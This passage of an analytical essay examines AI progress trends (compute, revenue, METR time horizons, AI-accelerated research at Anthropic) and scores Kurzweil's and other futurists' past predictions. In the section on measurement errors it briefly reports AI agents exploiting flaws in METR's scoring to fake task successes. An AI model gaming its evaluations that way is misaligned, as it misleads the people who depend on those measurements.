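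AI companies' combined revenue, which would eventually have to pay for all this, has grown faster each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds up the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini. He finds that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and when companies grow at different rates, their combined growth speeds up even if each company's rate stays constant. For example, if one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The individual rates may not last either. OpenAI's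 annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report.

### Better algorithms and lower prices

Developers also learn to train equally good models with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an error range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Multiplying this gain by the 4.5-fold annual growth in computation gives roughly thirteenfold annual growth in what researchers call effective compute.

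These gains came partly from larger budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retested the main innovations of the period and found that most of the savings came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run. Algorithms for small models had improved far more slowly than the earlier estimate implied.

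The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen faster than anything else in this field. In March 2025 Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on various benchmarks (standard tests). The price per token (a word or part of a word) fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test and score, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, prices halve about every two months. The steepest falls began only in 2024, so there is only about a year of data on them. The fall in price per token also overstates how much users save, because many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and so use more tokens.

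### How METR measures time horizons

None of these figures measures what AI can do. The best-known attempt to put ability on a scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a stated reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

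1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can work through many steps, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.
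3. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write it is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives the doubling time.

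If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task. These numbers are realistic, since Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes recent results of 16 hours or more at 50% reliability and three to four hours at 80%.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, at tasks that take people two hours. It is often misread as meaning that an AI system can work alone for two hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

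### How fast time horizons grow

The first row of the table gives the long-run rate from METR's original data. The next two give estimates that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). The last gives METR's more recent fit, as Metavert reports it.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
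| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 129 days (range 104 to 158) | 7.1-fold (range 5.0 to 11.4) |

*METR Time Horizons* found that the time horizons of recent models double about every three and a half months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The trend has continued since. In November 2026, METR published a new version, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

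These doubling times are shorter than the long-run one, but they may not still be shrinking. When METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The 2025 estimate of 135 days is also well within the error range of the latest fit. A single change of pace around 2024 would explain the figures about as well as continuous acceleration. One plausible cause is that developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily at about that time. In this method, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Spending on it could rise very fast at first because it started from a small share of the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets.

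### Errors in the horizons and in their growth

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had been timed on people (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported the resulting time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). At the latest growth rate, models would take about 15 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because the agents had exploited flaws in the scoring.

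The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reran the calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. A consistent error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, it would have recorded those tasks as too short and understated recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

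Doubling a task's length also need not make it harder by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a constant increase. Difficulty for AI hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models progressed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which could explain some of the growth in those years. The gains of 2025 are more impressive because they came where each doubling is harder.

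Lewis (2026) makes a broader philosophical objection to the scale in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so no chart can establish that ability itself is growing exponentially. Chess ratings have the same problem. Task length at least has a practical meaning, since an employer can put a value on a day of an engineer's work.

The most damaging criticism concerns the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check, and its human testers lack an employee's background knowledge. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, but also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from real research work inside OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important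 Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he calculated that the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would be less than two years behind the benchmark if it followed the same trend from a lower starting point. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to establish a trend. If the difference persists, METR's chart will have overstated both the length of the horizon for ordinary research work and its growth rate.

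### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The most direct evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the link between these tasks and wider real-world ability uncertain. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's finding.

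*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. As with chess ratings, a straight line on the index means exponential growth in the odds of success, and a steeper line means faster exponential growth. Since October 2025, the line has been an estimated 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

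With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that earlier index scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that those models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the result depends on unreleased models. He concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, from public models alone, a sceptic could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress.

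METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI itself and guesses that the share is about 80%. It thinks other factors helped start the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this last point. AI systems could not yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training.

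Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it leaves the public relying on the judgement of METR, which took no payment from Anthropic. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

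Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

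### How much does AI speed up the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose growth in computing power and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

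Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With computing power unchanged, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

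That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The tools are now far better, but their effect has become harder to measure. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which biases the comparison. From a later survey, METR (2026) concluded that reported speed probably overstates the value AI adds, partly because people take on extra tasks of little value that AI makes quick.

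Output counts can also overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the models have not improved eight times as fast. METR estimates that the gain is about twofold, which fits Cotra's argument that large increases in labour produce much smaller increases in progress.

Faster progress is also not enough for an intelligence explosion, which requires each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner. Tom Davidson, who researches such feedback loops, describes this one in three steps in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the METR findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step. They strengthen the case for the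 second only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, and some new algorithms may help only in larger training runs. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that conclusion is redacted.

### Why percentage scores can't keep growing exponentially

A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow exponentially only while it is low. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score had doubled about every 3.3 months, but it was now too high to double again.

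The Remote Labor Index will soon reach the same limit. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures the share in which their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best result of 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The score had doubled about every three months, and at that rate it would pass 100% in March 2027. Its growth therefore has to slow within months, even if AI keeps improving as fast as before.

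Converting scores to odds removes the 100% ceiling. On FrontierMath, the odds of a correct answer rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, a nearly 800-fold increase. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose 27-fold. But each comparison has only two points, which any kind of growth curve could fit. The second point also depends on which model is used. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, one doubling behind Fable 5.2.

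Models that solve a benchmark can still fail at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. METR found a similar weakness in November when it tested models on designing new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

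Epoch's result doesn't show that progress on such work is slow, because a model can improve from 20% to 82% of the required quality without passing any tasks, then pass many of them after a small further gain. Without scores for earlier models on the same tasks, no growth rate can be calculated.

### Which trends are exponential, and which are speeding up?

| Series | Latest growth rate | Years of data | Exponential? | Speeding up? |
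|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4- to 5-fold a year | 14 | Yes | No |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4-fold a year | 8 | Yes | No clear sign |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8-fold a year | 11 | The estimate assumes it | Not tested |
| Price of a fixed ability | 9- to 900-fold fall a year | 1 to 3 | Roughly | Too early to tell |
| Leading companies' revenue | 8-fold a year in early 2026 | Just over 2 | Yes | Yes, partly through a changing mix of companies |
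| Time horizons | Doubling about every 4 months | 7 | Yes | Probably once, around 2024 |
| Capabilities index | 1.4 to 1.9 times the earlier pace | About 4 | Yes, in odds of success | Yes |
| Percentage scores | None that could last | About 1 | Can't tell | Can't tell |

Time horizons are the strongest evidence of exponential growth in ability. They have risen from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to at least 16 hours, which is about fifteen doublings in seven years. Transistor counts took thirty years to double that many times. Growth may still reach a ceiling, but METR declines to estimate one because tiny changes in the early data would change the estimate enormously.

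The capabilities index provides the strongest evidence that progress is accelerating. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the leading models' scores had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's comparison starts at almost the same date, so the speed-up it measured is in addition to the one Epoch found. If METR's 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers also applies to Epoch's scale, the latest rate is about 21 points a year. Progress would then have sped up twice in under three years, while growth in training computation did not speed up.

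Two increases fit a curve that will keep steepening, but they also fit two unrelated boosts, one from reinforcement learning and one from AI assistants, each of which could level off. The boost from AI assistants is still the first measured case of the feedback that Good and Vinge described, though the evidence is one year of data, mainly from one company.

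## How accurate have forecasts based on exponential progress been?

Forecasters who extrapolate exponential trends have usually been right about the direction of change but too early with their dates. Most of the evidence concerns Kurzweil, who has published hundreds of dated predictions. Outside scorers judged a little over 40% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 correct, but only about 24% of his predictions for 2019.

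### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 were wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that 102 were either correct or "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book.

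| Kurzweil's verdict | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| Wrong, or about ten years off | 3 (3%) | 3 (2%) |

The book had not changed, so he must have divided its text differently or counted statements he had left out before. Like Modis with his milestones, he was judging his own forecasts, and he was generous. For example, he marked as correct a prediction that telephone calls would "routinely" include high-resolution moving images. In the same entry he acknowledged that most US wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls, and part of his evidence was Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010.

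### What outside volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the most careful outside scoring. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early did not all judge the same ones.

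Armstrong told the volunteers to be lenient about dates and count a prediction as true if it came true by the end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his predictions into a ten-year format. A prediction also had to be clear enough for someone who believed it in 1999 to profit from it. Volunteers could not give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording, but they had to accept predictions that now seemed trivial.

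In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 of 46 volunteers returned their scores. The table gives the share of all judgements in each category, with the 2019 figures from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
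| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The nine volunteers in the first round made 531 judgements, about three for each statement. They chose true or weakly true in 43% of these and false or weakly false in 46%. (Armstrong gives 42% for the first figure, apparently by adding rounded numbers.) One volunteer judged all 172 statements, a third of the total, but the results hardly changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, rated 30% true and 57% false. Its members chose which statements to judge, so their result is less reliable.

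The second round is more reliable, with 3,078 judgements, or about 29 for each statement. Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the statements against the world of 2019 and ignore later events. That mattered because the pandemic moved most classes and meetings online in early 2020, which made two false predictions temporarily true for reasons that had little to do with better technology.

Armstrong also measured how much these volunteers agreed. He scored "true" as 1 and "false" as 5, and calculated the standard deviation of each statement's scores. This would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the scores were spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the volunteers chose each extreme. The average was 0.97, which indicates moderate agreement. All the volunteers rejected five predictions, most of them about virtual reality, such as a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. They disagreed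 most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, on whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

Some of Kurzweil's statements were too obscure to judge well. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the call for volunteers, one person quoted a prediction about employees' "own learning and skill acquisition" and asked what he meant.

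The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for predicting little change in local roads. Splitting can also lower a score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a scorer who separates them records four misses instead of one.

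In all of these scorings, the volunteers knew whose predictions they were judging. A reader of Armstrong's first attempt proposed giving some judges a reversed version of each prediction, such as "will not be common" for "will be common", but Armstrong did not try this. People tend to agree with vague statements, so the percentages agreeing with the two versions might well have added up to more than 100%.

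### Four predictions under different rules

The next table compares Kurzweil's verdicts on four of his predictions for 2009 with verdicts based on a literal reading, allowing two extra years as Armstrong did.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict | Literal reading, up to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer performs about a trillion calculations a second | Correct | True, if graphics chips count |
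| The best supercomputers perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second | Essentially correct | False, but true by 2013 |
| People create most text by dictating to a computer | Partially correct | False, and still false |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | Essentially correct | False, but true much later |

Kurzweil supported the first prediction with a list of parts. A graphics card costing about $500 could perform 0.9 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the computer cost about the same. But the card reached that speed only on work it could divide into many similar calculations. The main processor of a good home computer performed tens of billions of operations a second, a small fraction of the predicted figure. The forecast was right about the speed a buyer could get for $1,000, though most programs ran far more slowly.

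The supercomputer forecast was a few years early. The fastest machine in November 2009 performed 1.76 quadrillion operations a second, about an eleventh of the predicted 20 quadrillion. Kurzweil pointed out that IBM was already building Sequoia, which was designed to reach 20 quadrillion. Sequoia began operating in 2012 and reached 16 quadrillion on the standard test, and China's Tianhe-2 passed 20 quadrillion in 2013. The record speed was doubling about every 13 months, so an elevenfold shortfall corresponds to a delay of just under four years.

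Kurzweil predicted that speech recognition would produce most text and that software would transcribe speech far more accurately than people. He conceded that speech recognition did not produce "the 'majority' of text", but still called the prediction partially correct because good dictation apps had appeared in late 2009. Armstrong marked it as false when he scored ten predictions himself. By 2017 the best systems did about as well as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls, but people still typed most of what they wrote.

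To defend his 1999 prediction that translating telephones would be "commonly used", Kurzweil cited several new smartphone apps, one of which had topped the download chart in Japan. He argued that he had not predicted they would be "ubiquitous", and admitted that people could disagree about what counts as "common". Phones that translate an ordinary call in progress became a mass-market product only in 2024, when Samsung built the feature into its main range, so the prediction was about 15 years early.

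Even people using similar rules can score the same predictions very differently. Armstrong judged five of his ten sample predictions to be at least weakly true. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be right accepted only one or two of the same ten.

### Vague wording and generous rounding

In the IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were unoriginal and that most of his other predictions had too many loopholes to test. In 2005, for instance, Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. This was false if taken literally, and if he meant only that people would carry small digital devices, it was hardly a prediction, because smartphones were already on sale.

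Kurzweil's verdict on three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, supports the charge. He had predicted that people would "commonly" use them by 2009 and marked this as correct, but he also cited a forecast that the main type he described would have only 6% of the chip market by 2015. For displays built into eyeglasses, he relied on looser wording. He had written only that such displays "are also used", so a few military and specialist products were enough to make the prediction true.

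The charge of unoriginality is harder to assess. Kurzweil's admirers credit his 1990 book with foreseeing the public internet. Rennie replied that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers. Armstrong did not score originality because even surprising ideas look obvious in hindsight. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it is easier to predict the spread of something that already exists.

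Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives Kurzweil by far the lowest score, 7%. Luu marked a list of predictions on Wikipedia because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it as evidence for the 86% figure. Armstrong used a different list, so the gap between 7% and his 43% partly reflects different predictions as well as stricter marking.

Luu's explanation of the errors is more useful than his percentage. He argues that Kurzweil rounds facts up until they fit an accelerating curve. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life expectancy, and would add more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's figures the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up. Life expectancy had been rising in a nearly straight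 line. In the United States it was about 79 years in 2011 and still about 79 in 2024. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his forecast date for gaining more than a year every year from 2011 to 2029.

Kurzweil's best defence is that critics choose the predictions that failed. Anissimov's seven examples could not show how often Kurzweil was right, and Kurzweil mentions another commentator who listed five misses and only three hits. But this defence doesn't work against Armstrong, whose volunteers assessed every statement and accepted fewer than half.

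Kurzweil also argues that an error of a few years is unimportant when critics say that something will take centuries or never happen. In a film he made, a computer fails a test of human-like conversation in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asks whose vision that would support. It would clearly support his over that of someone who had said "never". But Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and an exponential curve is supposed to predict timing. If a quantity doubles every year, a forecast four years early overstates it by a factor of 16.

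Kurzweil had earlier applied his law to all technology, but in the same review he wrote that it "does not apply to non-information technologies", such as razors. This narrower version fits the evidence on costs and patents much better. But it no longer supports many of his predictions about medicine, transport and the economy, unless he can show that those fields have become information technologies.

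### Did hardware forecasts do better?

Over ten years, Kurzweil's forecasts of computing speed were more accurate than his forecasts of how people would use computers. The trillion-calculation computer arrived on time and the supercomputer was less than four years late, but dictation never replaced typing. Dictation technology can be ready long before people prefer it, because dictating a report means talking aloud in an office and correcting the errors, whereas people can buy a faster chip without changing their habits.

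The hardware forecasts also failed over longer periods. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. After inflation, that budget was about $6,100, enough for four of the best graphics cards for home computers and a machine to hold them. Together the cards could perform about 54 trillion ordinary operations a second, or about 430 trillion in low-precision arithmetic. The forecast was therefore 50 to 400 times too high.

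The error came from the assumed growth rate. To get from a trillion calculations per $1,000 in 2009 to five quadrillion in 2019, performance per dollar had to rise 5,000-fold, doubling about every ten months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have risen 32-fold, and the forecast would have been about 160 times too high. Kurzweil had expected doubling times to keep shrinking, but they lengthened.

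Kurzweil's 2005 forecast has the same problem. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares it with data from his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^16 operations a second in 2023, but the best machine in his data provided about a hundredth of that. He forecast 10^26 for the mid-2040s. To get there from the 2023 level, performance per dollar would have to grow a trillionfold in 22 years, doubling every six and a half months. If it grew at the recent rate for AI chips, about 30% a year, $1,000 would buy roughly 3 × 10^16 operations a second by then. *The Singularity Is Nearer* still presents the trend but, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, gives no new figure for it.

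Luu, who followed the chip industry at the time, recalls that engineers widely expected the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors ran faster without using more power. It was even a topic in undergraduate courses. Specialists could have warned Kurzweil, but he relied on the shape of the curve, which showed no sign that the scaling would end.

Kurzweil was also wrong about what future hardware would be made of. He predicted that by 2019 lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common form of circuit and electronic memory would have fully replaced spinning disks. Computers still use silicon, and data centres still buy large numbers of hard disks. One reader of Armstrong's results concluded that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was much better on software. The reader cited speech recognition, live captions and machine translation, which had all become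 good only shortly before 2020, and Kurzweil's prediction that neural networks would be widely used. These examples support the reader's conclusion, but it remains an impression because Armstrong's totals don't separate hardware from software.

*Halfway to the Singularity* also reports that many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. Accurate speech recognition roughly fits that pattern, but translating telephones took until 2024. Nobody rescored the whole list in 2020. Armstrong noted only that people had suggested a ten-year delay, and one of his readers thought it more likely that Kurzweil expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. If so, predictions made in 1999 would come true ten years late for 2009 but twenty years late for 2019. Most of the predictions also describe things that stay true once they have happened, so the number that have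 come true tends to rise over time.

### What would a good score be?

A hit rate means little without a baseline, the score a simpler method could have achieved. Forecasters can get nearly everything right by predicting only what is almost certain. They can also score low if they make only surprising predictions, even when a few of these turn out to be very valuable.

One standard way to include the baseline is a skill score:

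skill = (H − B)/(1 − B)

Here H is the forecaster's hit rate and B is the baseline's. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the baseline. With Armstrong's figure of 43% for 2009, Kurzweil's skill would be 0.29 if an ordinary well-informed person in 1999 would have got 20% right, and −0.14 if that person would have got 50% right. Nobody knows which baseline is closer to the truth. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was far better than chance, but when readers asked how he knew, he said it was a subjective impression and that he saw no decent way to establish a base rate.

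One reader remembered that in high school he had marked in the book's margins which predictions he agreed with. Those notes would have been a real baseline, though a generous one, because judging a prediction is easier than thinking of it. Another reader proposed using as a baseline a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future by psychic means. McMoneagle predicted that the average computer would have 128 megabytes of main memory in 2008. New computers that year typically had at least 16 times as much, and extending the exponential trend would have given a much closer estimate.

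Some predictions also depend on the same trend. If computing gets cheaper on schedule, predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers may all come true together. A list of 172 statements therefore contains far fewer than 172 independent tests, and a high or low score may depend on one or two trends.

Other forecasters' records provide a rough comparison. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge the list and published the results in 2002. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady improvement in the underlying components. Because the same two people made all the predictions at the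 same time, the difference between fields is some of the best evidence that exponential trends help forecasters.

In 2022, Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu scored predictions by several professional futurists, including the physicist Michio Kaku and the business writer Patrick Dixon, and by Bryan Caplan, an economist known for betting on his views.

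| Forecaster | Scorer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, computing and communications | Albright | About 80% |
| Kahn and Wiener, other fields | Albright | Under 50% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 47% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 44% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 35% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 43% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 24% |
| Caplan | Luu | 100% |
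| Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Kurzweil, Wikipedia list | Luu | 7% |
| Kaku | Luu | 3% |

Arb Research left out predictions it could not decide. Doing the same for Kurzweil raises his score for 2009 to 48%, about the same as Clarke's. Even this comparison is rough, because the writers often looked several decades ahead, which is harder, and they and Kurzweil did not answer a common list of questions. Luu's figures are comparable only with one another. They also show that hit rates can mislead, since Caplan got everything right mainly by betting against other people's extreme forecasts.

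The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a better format. Since 2018 he has published predictions with dates and scored them every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) marks predictions green if they were right, red if they were too pessimistic and blue if they were too optimistic. The colours show which way he errs, which a single percentage would not. But many of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than", such as a flying car on general sale no earlier than 2036. These stay correct as long as the event doesn't happen, so Brooks has the same advantage as Caplan.

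### Dated forecasts of machine intelligence

Forecasts of human-level or superhuman AI matter most to the singularity debate, and few of them have reached their dates.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than people at every intellectual task, more likely than not before 2001 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers costing $10 million with enough power for human-level AI before 2010 | Came true, on his estimate of the power needed |
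| Moravec, 1988 | The same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Came true about ten years early |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common within fifty years | Open until 2038 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Failed, if it means a working system by 2023 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence not before 2005 and not after 2030 | First half held, second half open |
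| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity by 2045 | Open |

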